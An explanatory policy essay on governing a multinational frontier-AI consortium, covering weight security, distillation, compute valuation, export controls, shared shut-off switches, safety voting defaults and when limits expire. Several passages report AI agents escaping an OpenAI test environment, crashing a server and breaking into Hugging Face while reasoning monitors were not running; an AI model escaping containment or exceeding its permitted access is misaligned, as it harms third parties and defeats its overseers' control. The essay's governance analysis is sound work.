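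Physical access is a more serious weakness. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys used by software inside the protected area on AMD machines, and the keys that sign the reports on Intel machines. The Intel keys also let them fake the assurance that a workload was running under Nvidia's protection. Intel and AMD replied that these features are not designed to withstand physical attacks. So confidential computing is useful against hackers and dishonest employees who have no access to the hardware, but B, C and D should not rely on it alone against A, which owns the building. They could add their own inspectors, cameras and tamper-evident seals.

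Several computers can run a model without decrypting it if each calculates with a separate part of the weights, so that no single computer ever has all of them. In 2023, a system called PUMA ran a model with seven billion weights this way on three servers. It took about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word), or about 33 hours for a 400-token answer. Researchers have since found faster methods, but frontier models are many times larger than the one PUMA ran.

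### What leaves in people's heads

Even a member that never held the weights leaves with engineers who know which training methods worked and, just as usefully, which expensive experiments failed. This knowledge could save B's engineers months of work on a rival model.

Courts can deal with copied files much better than with what people remember. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before starting a company that Uber bought. The download left records, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. An engineer who remembers how to schedule a training run leaves no such record. Some contracts therefore contain a residuals clause, which lets people use what they remember as long as they didn't memorise it deliberately. B would want one, because without it B's engineers could hardly work again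 without risking a lawsuit. A would object that the clause gives away the methods it most wants to protect.

Employment law also limits what the members can agree to. California, where many leading AI companies have offices, does not enforce most promises not to work for a competitor. English courts may enforce a reasonable one, and employers there can keep departing staff at home on full pay. If a leading developer releases a model every three months, an engineer's knowledge will be two releases out of date after six months at home.

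The members therefore need to protect the secrets themselves. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists confidentiality agreements, staff training, security restrictions and exit interviews as the usual measures, and says companies should identify which aspects of their AI they consider confidential. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so if the remaining members let B's staff leave without written duties, they may weaken their case against other people too.

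A could also keep B's engineers off the most sensitive work from the start. But a member that joins mainly to learn would then get little for its $160 million a year.

### Imitating the model from its answers

A former member with access through an interface can try to rebuild the model by distillation. The member sends the model many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It never sees the original weights, and it needs much less computing power than the consortium used.

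DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed in January 2025 how well a smaller model can learn from a stronger one when the stronger model's owner cooperates. It trained a smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model, and the smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, that version solved 47%.

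Distillation can also happen without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. B could collect that many answers without fake accounts in about a month of ordinary use if its government offices and companies sent 500,000 questions a day.

The consortium can limit how much B uses the interface, hide the model's intermediate reasoning and look for questions that seem designed to produce training data, but each measure makes the service worse for honest users. The consortium also needs a contractual ban, because copyright may not protect machine-written answers. The ban should cover answers that B collected while still a member, because otherwise B could build its collection before giving notice.

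A distilled model is usually weaker than the original and may lack its safeguards. Interface access therefore mostly delays a determined rival rather than stopping it. It is still much safer than handing over the weights, which would give B the whole model on the first day.

### Duties of secrecy and security after exit

B's surviving obligations should last as long as what they cover needs protection. A training method may be worthless to competitors after three years, so a fixed period is reasonable. A model that can help someone build a weapon stays dangerous after better models appear. If B keeps a copy, its duty to guard that copy should last until B destroys it or the remaining members agree that the model no longer needs protection.

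The agreement could require B to meet one of the five security levels for model weights that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024, since a promise of "reasonable security" would be too vague. The levels range from stopping amateurs to withstanding attacks by the most capable states. The agreement could also require regular inspections and immediate notice of a theft. It should forbid B to move the weights or remove their safeguards without consent. It also has to specify who pays for these measures, since B may have left because it was short of money.

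If B is a company, a competitor could buy it after it leaves the consortium. The Open Invention Network ends a member's licence to the network's patents if a change of control leaves that member unable to share its own patents. For weights, the duty should apply before the sale, because ending a licence afterwards does not remove the file from the buyer's computers.

The remaining members owe duties to B as well. Suppose B contributed hospital records for training. A can delete the records when B leaves, but A can be confident of removing their influence on the model only by retraining it without them. B should therefore negotiate limits on how the others use and publish the model before it supplies the data.

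Damages can compensate the other members for lost sales but cannot reverse a leak of the weights, so the members need to give B a continuing reason to meet its security duties. They could pay B for its share in yearly instalments from a neutral account, and stop the payments if an arbitrator finds that B has broken one of those duties.

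## Who keeps the shared computing power?

A member that leaves without the model may still own part of the machines that trained it. The machines look easier to divide than the model, because members can count and sell chips, and once D hands its chips to A, D no longer has them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty based on these properties, under which governments would limit AI training by tracking chips through supply records, electricity use and inspections. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier model needs thousands of them.

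A shared computing cluster stands on one member's land, which gives that member power over it. The machines also lose most of their value within a few years, so a departing member's payment depends heavily on when it leaves and how the agreement values them.

### What D's share is worth

Suppose the example consortium buys a $40 billion cluster and D leaves after two years. If the agreement uses book value, accountants write the cost down by the same amount each year. With a five-year schedule, they write off $8 billion a year, so the cluster has a book value of $24 billion when D leaves, and D's 16% is worth $3.84 billion. With a three-year schedule, the book value is $13.3 billion and D gets $2.13 billion, which is $1.71 billion less for the same machines.

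Companies disagree about what lifetime to assume for servers. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. Later that year the investor Michael Burry argued that such lifetimes are too long for chips with a product cycle of two or three years.

To see what each rule encourages, suppose used machines really lose 40% of their value every year. D's 16% would then be worth the following:

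| Years after purchase | Book value over five years | Book value over three years | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.12 billion | $4.27 billion | $3.84 billion |
| 2 | $3.84 billion | $2.13 billion | $2.30 billion |
| 3 | $2.56 billion | $0 | $1.38 billion |
| 4 | $1.28 billion | $0 | $0.83 billion |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $0.50 billion |

Under the five-year rule, D gains most by leaving after two years, when the others would pay it $1.54 billion more than its share would sell for. B and C have the same incentive to leave. If all three hold put options at book value, A could owe them $11.5 billion for machines worth $6.9 billion.

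Under the three-year rule, D gains a little by leaving after one year but loses by leaving any later. A then has a reason to push D out. After three years, D's share has a book value of zero but is worth $1.38 billion, so A would profit from any clause that let it force a sale. A chip shortage could create the same incentive under either rule, because two-year-old machines might then be worth more than their book value.

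Using market value removes these incentives, but few buyers exist for a whole cluster, and the price of a single used chip doesn't include the building, the cooling or the network. A valuer could start from the rental price of computing time, estimate what the remaining hours would earn and subtract the running costs. The agreement should also fix the valuation date, because if values fall by 40% a year, D's $2.30 billion would shrink by almost $100 million in the first month of a dispute.

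### Machine time, separate sites or an outside buyer

D could instead give up its votes and keep the right to 16% of the cluster's hours until it wears out. A would not have to raise any cash, and nobody would have to value the cluster. D would bear the fall in value and should keep paying its share of the electricity and staff costs.

If A owes D money and pays it in machine time, the agreement must specify whether the debt is in dollars or hours. When rental prices fall by 40% a year, D can get two-thirds more hours for a dollar debt by waiting a year, so D would delay. If the debt is in hours, D would want to use them at once, perhaps just when the others need the whole cluster for training.

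Physical division frees D from A's management, though D has to move its machines or rent space from A. Division hurts the smaller owner most. If speed is proportional to size, a training run that takes 90 days on the whole cluster takes 107 days on the 84% that remains and about a year and a half on D's 16%. D loses much less if it only wants to run finished models, because each copy of a model needs relatively few chips.

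An outside buyer would give D cash without any payment from the other members. But the buyer would own machines in A's building, subject to A's law, so would offer less. A sale works better when the whole consortium closes, since the members can then sell the cluster and divide the money.

### How EuroHPC divides its supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body that buys supercomputers together with European countries. Under its 2021 founding regulation, it owns the largest machines and co-owns mid-range ones with the country or countries backing the host site. A computing centre at the host site operates each machine.

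The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the largest machines, and up to 35% for mid-range ones. It gets machine time in proportion to what it paid, and the host country or group of countries gets the rest.

EuroHPC must keep its largest machines for at least five years after they pass their acceptance tests. Its board can then transfer a machine to the host centre, sell it to someone else or decommission it. For mid-range machines, EuroHPC's part passes to the host centre once the machine has fully depreciated. For either kind of transfer, the host pays the residual value. The hosting agreement must cover how to calculate that value, and EuroHPC must sign the agreement before it starts buying the machine. The parties therefore settle the valuation rule before they know whom it will favour, and an AI consortium could easily do the same.

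Selling one of the largest machines requires 75% of the votes. The EU has half of them, and the states that paid for that machine divide the other half in proportion to their contributions. If a single country paid the whole national share, it and the EU can each block a sale.

Members can leave EuroHPC on six months' notice. They remain bound by obligations that EuroHPC approved or incurred before the notice, and the withdrawal article provides no payment to departing members. However, former members that helped pay for machines under an earlier regulation from 2018 kept their votes on those machines. D could ask for a similar right to vote on the cluster's upkeep or sale until the others had paid for its share.

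EuroHPC ends on 31 December 2033, or earlier if the EU or all the other members withdraw. It then transfers the machines to their hosts at residual value, sells them or decommissions them. After EuroHPC pays its debts, the remaining members share any surplus in proportion to their contributions, so a country that left the year before gets nothing, as at CERN.

These rules depend on a court that a frontier AI consortium may not have. All the hosts are in EU countries, and every hosting agreement gives the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes.

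### What changes for AI gigafactories

In January 2026 the EU added rules for AI gigafactories, which are data centres large enough to train and run very large AI models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and requires the participating countries to at least match it. A consortium that can include companies pays the rest and all the running costs. Each public funder still gets machine time in proportion to what it paid, but only payments towards the purchase cost count.

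EuroHPC owns the EU's part for at least five years, as with its largest supercomputers. The main change is that if ownership then passes to the consortium, the consortium covers the residual value with computing time instead of cash. This protects the operator from a large bill but keeps the EU dependent on the operator. The regulation has no conversion rate, so each hosting agreement will need one. It will also need a good definition of residual value, because equipment written down over five years would have no book value left to convert.

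The EU can also buy the same amount of computing time in advance without owning any machines. The partners then have no machines to value or divide when the contract ends, but the EU would probably have a weaker claim if the operator went bankrupt.

A public body made up of the European Commission and the countries that pay provides some protection against the operator. The operator needs this body's approval for a change of control or to move critical assets out of the EU. That would stop a company from shipping the chips abroad, but it would protect much less against the government of the country where the chips are located.

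### The host's advantage

If A is a state, it can send police to the data centre or pass a law that puts the site under its control. It might owe compensation, but money would not replace the computing time that B, C and D had planned to use.

In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, because it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Partners with leverage over the host country can push back, as China did, but B, C and D may have no leverage if all the machines are in A's country.

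A government can also leave the machines with their owners and restrict who may use them. The United States did this on 19 November 2026. It already limited the export of advanced AI chips to China, but since 2009 the Commerce Department had not treated renting out computing power as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres in other countries could therefore give Chinese customers remote access to chips that required a licence to ship to China.

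The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of that gap. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

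Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing power, and notes that linked data centres count together. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 760 would have cost about $24 million.

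Suppose D has a Chinese parent company. Its 16% of a $40 billion cluster is far above the threshold. D would still own its share, but A might need an American licence to give D its machine time. D would want to sell, and A could offer very little, knowing that D could not use its share. To prevent this, the agreement could require the others to buy D out at the value its share had just before the restriction.

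The United States can do this even if the cluster is in another country. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", because American technology goes into the chips. If A were the United States, moving the machines to B's country would protect them from seizure by A but not from A's export controls.

### Spreading the machines across countries

Forethought proposes an equal split between the United States and the other founders. A would host $20 billion worth of machines, and B, C and D together would host the same amount. If A seized its half and lost access to the rest, it would have 50% of the machines instead of 52%, but it would no longer have to share them or win votes. B, C and D could match A only by linking their sites, because each alone would have a third as much.

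Spreading the sites also costs money. Forethought expects electricity to be cheaper in the United States than in most of the other founding countries, and members need very fast networks to train one model across distant sites. Each small member also becomes a host that can take or restrict part of the cluster.

A second location can make a government negotiate for data it could previously demand, as happened with SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT stored copies of its messages at a data centre in the United States, and after the September 2001 attacks the US Treasury obtained some of them by subpoena. SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland and, from 2010, stopped storing messages sent within Europe at the American centre. The Treasury regained access to them that year, but only after the United States had negotiated an agreement with the EU.

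A neutral country that is not a member has less reason to take the machines, but it could do so just as easily, or give in to pressure from a stronger state. It may also struggle to get the chips. The American rule now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States that meet reporting conditions.

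### Switches and keys

Forethought would also give every founder access to shut-off switches to guard against a breakaway by the United States, but it leaves open whether one country could use them alone.

If one member could shut down the cluster alone, the cluster would only be as reliable as its least reliable member. A hacker might steal one member's codes, or a new government might want to end the project. A member could also threaten a shutdown to gain bargaining power. A $40 billion cluster written down over five years loses about $22 million in book value every day, whether or not it is running. If D were in a dispute over the $1.54 billion between the book value and the market value of its share, threatening a ten-week shutdown would be enough to make paying D look cheaper.

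Requiring several members to act together reduces this danger but makes the switch less reliable in an emergency. Suppose that the four members decide independently, that each has a 5% chance each year of trying to shut the cluster down without good reason, and that B, C and D would each have a 90% chance of acting if A seized it.

| Members needed for a shutdown | Chance of an unjustified shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping A after a seizure |
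|---|---|---|
| One | 18.5% | 99.9% |
| Two | 1.4% | 97.2% |
| Three | 0.05% | 72.9% |

On these figures, two is clearly the best number. The result is less reassuring if the small members are close allies or use the same faulty software, because they might then make the same mistake.

A switch that only cuts the electricity also gives little protection against the host, which can reconnect the power. A better design would make the chips stop unless they received new codes every month from three of the four members, so that any two could halt the cluster by refusing. A would then have to bypass the controls in the chips themselves, which would be easier because it controls the building. Scher and colleagues want developers to build tamper-resistant monitoring into chips, but expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. Any inspectors whom B, C and D already keep in A's data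 centre to guard the weights could also monitor the chips.

The others should replace D's key on the day they pay for D's share. If they replaced the key earlier, D would lose its say over the machines while A still owed D money.

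## Who decides on safety while the members disagree?

The agreement needs a default for safety disputes because, while the members argue, a model is either available to customers or not, and a training run either continues or stops. In a budget dispute, by contrast, the members can keep spending at last year's level until they agree. The default could be "stop unless approved", where nothing goes ahead until enough members consent, or "proceed unless blocked", where the operator carries on until enough members object.

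Suppose A and B want to publish a new model's weights on Monday, while C and D fear that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If decisions require three of the four votes, neither pair can win. Under the first default, the weights stay unpublished, and under the second, A and B can publish them. Even a fast expert procedure takes weeks, and if the weights are published on Monday, thousands of people could have downloaded them by the time it ends.

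### What happens without a rule for restarting

OpenAI had to decide several times whether to continue its cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of the test environment. Not For Private Gain (2026), the work of legal advocates, reconstructs the sequence. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public does not know whether anyone outside the team had to approve the restart. In a consortium, a useful rule would let any member stop a test after an incident like the one on 4 July and require a vote to start it again.

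OpenAI has since moved towards the stricter default for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Ideally this would be a safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI treats this as a goal and concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

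Stopping can also do harm. Member A might need to install a security patch tonight, or hospitals might depend on a model that member C wants to switch off. A rival might be about to release something just as dangerous, in which case a delay costs money and protects nobody. The default should therefore depend on what the members can undo. Nobody can recall published weights, so publication should wait for approval. A patch that only tightens safeguards can go ahead at once. When a model is already in use, members could go back to the previous version while they argue.

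MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought uses both defaults, perhaps unintentionally. Deploying a model or releasing its weights requires a two-thirds vote, but halting a training run is not on the draft's list of major decisions. An ordinary majority would decide it, so the United States could continue a run that every other member wanted to stop. The other founders would still have their shut-off switches, and the members could write a halting rule into the scaling policy that the treaty requires them to adopt. The gap is still strange, because MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

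### The voting rules compared

Suppose that A, B, C and D judge each release independently. Each has a 70% chance of objecting to an unsafe release and a 20% chance of objecting to a safe one. The table shows the share of releases that each rule would stop. In the middle columns, each rule sets the votes needed to release a model, and in the last two, the same votes are needed to stop it.

| Who must agree | Unsafe releases stopped, if release needs the votes | Safe releases stopped | Unsafe releases stopped, if a halt needs the votes | Safe releases stopped |
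|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, as operator or through its 52% | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Two-thirds of the votes | 80% | 21% | 68% | 10% |
| Two-thirds of the votes and of the members | 94% | 28% | 55% | 2% |
| Three of the four members | 92% | 18% | 65% | 3% |
| All four members | 99% | 59% | 24% | 0.2% |

With "stop unless approved", even the weakest rule stops as many unsafe releases as the best rule does with "proceed unless blocked". The default matters most under the unanimity rule. Switching from "stop unless approved" to "proceed unless blocked" replaces each member's veto over a release with a veto over a halt, and the share of unsafe releases stopped falls from 99% to 24%. The default makes no difference only when A decides alone, because a single decider cannot deadlock.

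A weighted majority gives the same result as leaving the decision to the operator, since A has 52% of the vote. Under the two-thirds vote alone, A needs only one ally. MacAskill's double test also requires three of the four members to agree, so any two small members can block a release. This raises the share of unsafe releases stopped from 80% to 94%.

The double test also lets A block a release alone. If a release needed only the approval of three of the four members, A would need a second objector to block it, like everyone else. With A's extra veto, the share of unsafe releases blocked rises by only two percentage points, while the share of safe releases blocked rises by ten.

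Whether every member should have a veto depends on how bad an unsafe release would be. If ten of every 100 proposed releases are unsafe, giving each member a veto stops 0.76 more unsafe releases and 37 more safe ones than requiring two objections would, or about 49 safe releases for each unsafe one. Blocking that many safe releases would clearly not be worthwhile for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad cooking advice, but it might be for a model that could help start a pandemic. The founders could reserve individual vetoes for a short list of dangers and require two objections to block anything else.

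### When the members make the same mistake

These figures assume that the members make mistakes independently, but A runs the tests, and the others may know only what A's report contains. If everyone relies on that report and reaches the same verdict for half of all releases, the two-objection rule stops 81% of unsafe releases instead of 92%, and individual vetoes stop 85% instead of 99%. If the members always rely on the report, every rule in the table stops 70% of unsafe releases and 20% of safe ones, the same as if one member decided alone.

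Something similar happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Regulators elsewhere largely relied on the American approval, and few examined the aircraft's new flight-control system themselves. Boeing had not fully explained how powerful that system had become. Two crashes followed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. European regulators ran their own flight tests before they let the aircraft fly again.

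Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's monitors for reading models' written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders who had relied on those monitors would all have missed the same warning. B, C and D therefore need their own testers with direct access to the model, and preferably different tests. This would probably improve their decisions more than changing the voting rule again.

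### When a safety vote is worth money

A member can also object to a release it considers safe in order to win concessions. If a new model would earn the consortium $100 million a month, and the members share the income by ownership, each month of delay costs D $16 million and the others $84 million. D can therefore afford to hold out for a cheaper contract or a bigger share of the computing time. The others might give in even if they are sure D is bluffing.

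If B, C and D each object to one in five of the releases they believe to be safe, the two-objection rule blocks 38% of safe releases instead of 18%, and individual vetoes block 79% instead of 59%. Bargaining can also suppress honest objections. A can offer C cheap computing time to withdraw one, and under the double test A has to persuade only two of the three small members, so it can choose the two that ask for least.

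The agreement could forbid members from linking safety votes to other issues, though this would be hard to enforce when the same ministers also discuss trade and defence. Requiring objectors to give reasons would probably help more. They might have to name a test that the model failed or one that nobody has run, and the objection could lapse after 30 days if the model passed that test. The agreement should not demand proof that the model is dangerous, because nobody may have tested for the most worrying dangers.

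### Safety authorities that do not own the asset

The members could instead give the decision to somebody who gains nothing from the release. American nuclear power works this way. The Atomic Energy Commission used to both promote and regulate nuclear power, but in 1974 Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric ran the plant and owned about 42% of it. Another electricity company owned the same share, and two smaller ones owned the rest. The owners could not vote to keep the reactors running, and the plant stayed shut for about two years, until the commission approved a restart. The other owners, who had to buy electricity elsewhere,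 sued Philadelphia Electric, which settled for more than $100 million. An AI consortium could similarly give an outside body the power to stop the operator, and require the operator to compensate its partners if the stop was its own fault.

OpenAI has the clearest example at a frontier lab. A nonprofit controls its business, which is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders). The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. The committee has four members, according to Fortune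 (2025). OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to the company's leaders, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris summit.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. However, *Not For Private Gain* found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. As of September, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Part-time directors who depend on the company for information may repeat its mistakes even if they are legally independent.

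The scope of the committee's authority also matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, bars the company from deploying a model with unacceptable remaining risk until it has reduced that risk. This is a "stop unless approved" rule, but OpenAI assesses the risk itself and submits major changes to the framework to the committee for oversight, not approval. The framework mostly covers models already available to outsiders, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests. A consortium's safety authority therefore needs power over training and internal use as well as release.

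An operator may also stop its own release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026). This is good evidence that an operator can be cautious under pressure, but it doesn't give B, C and D the right to require the same caution next time.

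Anthropic separates safety from ownership differently, through a Long-Term Benefit Trust that has five trustees and holds a special class of shares. Anthropic says this arrangement insulates the trustees from any financial interest in the company. When it announced a new trustee, Anthropic explained that the Trust selects board members and advises the company's leaders. According to Anthropic, the Trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, as a director. Choosing directors can change how a company behaves for years, but it is a slow way to settle a dispute about an imminent release.

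Microsoft and OpenAI came closest to a safety authority shared between partners. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the two had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021, to review models above agreed capability thresholds before release. Yet in 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this to an investigation by The New Yorker.

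If the report is right, the partners formally had the stricter default, but one of them could already run the model. In the example consortium, A can too. Splitting the encryption key would not prevent this if A had kept a copy of the model from training.

### Should an outvoted member have a right to leave?

Suppose the members approve a release by three to one, and D still believes the model is dangerous. An ordinary withdrawal might take a year, during which D would keep paying. D might want a special right to leave at once and be paid for its share.

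One argument for this right is conscience. D's parliament or directors may be unwilling to pay for something they consider a threat to their own people. Delaware company law has a rough equivalent. Stockholders who did not vote for certain mergers can demand that the company pay them a fair price for their shares in cash, as set by a court.

D's departure would also be harder to dismiss than a spoken warning, because D would be giving up its share of a valuable model. Regulators and customers would want to know why it left. The possibility of D leaving might restrain A before the vote, since A and the others would have to buy D's share and replace the $160 million that D contributes each year.

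The argument against the right to leave is that it removes the most cautious member when the others most need that member's caution. While D is a member, A needs two allies to pass the double test. After D leaves, A holds about 62% of the remaining votes and needs only one ally to reach two-thirds of the votes and two of the three members. The share of unsafe releases that get through rises from about 6% to 15%, even if D was no better at spotting danger than anyone else. The released model could still affect D's people, and D would have no vote on the next one.

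The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality may be the first to move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people most likely to fight for improvement. AI companies have had a version of this problem. According to an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues in 2020 after clashes with its leadership and founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals. They could set their own rules at the new company but no longer had a say in OpenAI's. A departure may also go unheeded as a warning. OpenAI's then head of safety systems announced he was leaving days before the Hugging Face break-in, and the tests continued, whatever his reasons were.

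The second argument is stronger if D's safety vote disappears when D leaves, but the agreement could pass that vote, without the shares, to an independent reviewer. A would then still need two others to agree. The members could instead leave D's vote unfilled and still require three approvals, which would give A, B and C a veto each. That would stop 97% of unsafe releases but also 49% of safe ones, so the reviewer is the better choice unless the model is exceptionally dangerous.

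The right would also need limits, or members could invent safety concerns whenever they wanted their money back. D should have to give its reasons in writing before the vote, and should get no better price than a member that leaves in the ordinary way. It should not get a copy of the weights, since asking for one would contradict its claim that the model is too dangerous to release. Its duty of secrecy should not stop it from telling regulators what it saw, because otherwise only the consortium's members would know why D had left.

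## When should a consortium or a limit on AI expire?

D would have less need for a special right to leave if the agreement expired every few years unless D and the others renewed it. States that jointly limit AI development, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model, must also decide when the limit should end.

### Four kinds of ending

With a fixed expiry date, members know from the start how long they are committed, and nobody has to judge whether a condition has been met. Microsoft and OpenAI moved to fixed dates after trying to tie Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI. But founders choose the date when they know least about the project. A five-year cap on training might end a year before researchers learn how to control the next models, or long after they have.

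Having an agreement expire when a specified event happens ties its ending to its purpose, which works well if everyone can see whether the event has happened. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) gives two examples. In 1995 the UN Security Council decided that certain sanctions would end after the secretary-general reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace agreement. In 1999 it imposed sanctions on the Taliban that would end once the Taliban handed over Osama bin Laden for trial. American forces killed him in 2011, so that event can no longer happen. A limit that lasts until scientists know how to control very capable AI could also outlive its purpose, or continue because the members cannot agree on whether the scientists have succeeded.

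Under a review clause, the agreement ends on a set date unless the members vote to continue it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required such a decision after 25 years, and in 1995 its members made the treaty permanent. By then they knew far more about how it worked than its founders had. The drawback is that a member whose vote is needed can demand concessions. If the example consortium needs two-thirds of the votes and three of its four members to renew, A can block renewal alone, and any two of the others can block it together. Each may ask for cheaper computing time in return for voting to renew.

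An interim agreement lets members start work before they settle the hardest questions, but a member that prefers the interim terms has a reason to stall, as the United States did at Intelsat. In Forethought's draft AI treaty, the deadline for permanent terms depends on when AGI arrives, which an expert committee would decide if necessary. A member that liked the interim terms could therefore argue to the committee that AGI had not arrived, and might delay the deadline until 2045, the latest date the treaty allows.

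If the members cannot agree, a fixed date or a failed review ends the agreement, while an event clause or an interim agreement usually keeps the old terms in force. Ending a shared business is often tolerable, because the members can sell the assets and start again. For a limit on dangerous training, expiry is probably the worse default, because a state could use even a short gap to train a dangerous model, and the other members could not undo that training.

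### Conditions for relaxing a limit

Finke looked for guidance in eight precedents: the START treaty on nuclear weapons, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty on warships, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the agreements to protect the ozone layer. None specifies how to tell that the agreement has achieved its purpose and can end. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

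Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO agree on a cap on training compute and raise it in steps as they meet certain conditions. A high enough cap would amount to no limit at all. Four criteria determine how good a condition is:

- *Accuracy*: the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper.
- *Verifiability*: the states can tell when they have met it.
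- *Sovereignty*: each state keeps some freedom to change its mind.
- *Precedent*: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy highest, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming the states fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
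| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state leave | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The states specify a condition later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

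These grades are one author's judgement, and some are debatable. An absence of incidents gets a high grade for verifiability, but Finke notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also stage incidents. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so the states would have to agree on how few incidents would allow the limit to expire.

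Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition graded high for accuracy, but it is hard to measure. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none of them obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. States that had raised the cap after the first result would have acted too early.

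Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the states could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave earlier, at short notice, because of extraordinary events.

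This gives the states time to learn how the cap affects safety research before they decide when to relax it. But a state that wants the cap to end only has to reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of states could be enough. The treaty could also keep the cap in force until the states approved new conditions, as Intelsat did with its interim terms, but states that wanted to keep the cap could then stall.

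### The end-of-term problem

A known end date changes what members do before it arrives. Finke points out that if AI developers are confident the states will not renew a cap, they can use its last months to prepare for larger training runs. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, so building could begin at least a year before the cap ends. A cap that covers only training runs would not forbid this. The states could ban the preparations too, but that would make the agreement harder to enforce. Companies and other interest groups would also know when to concentrate their lobbying.

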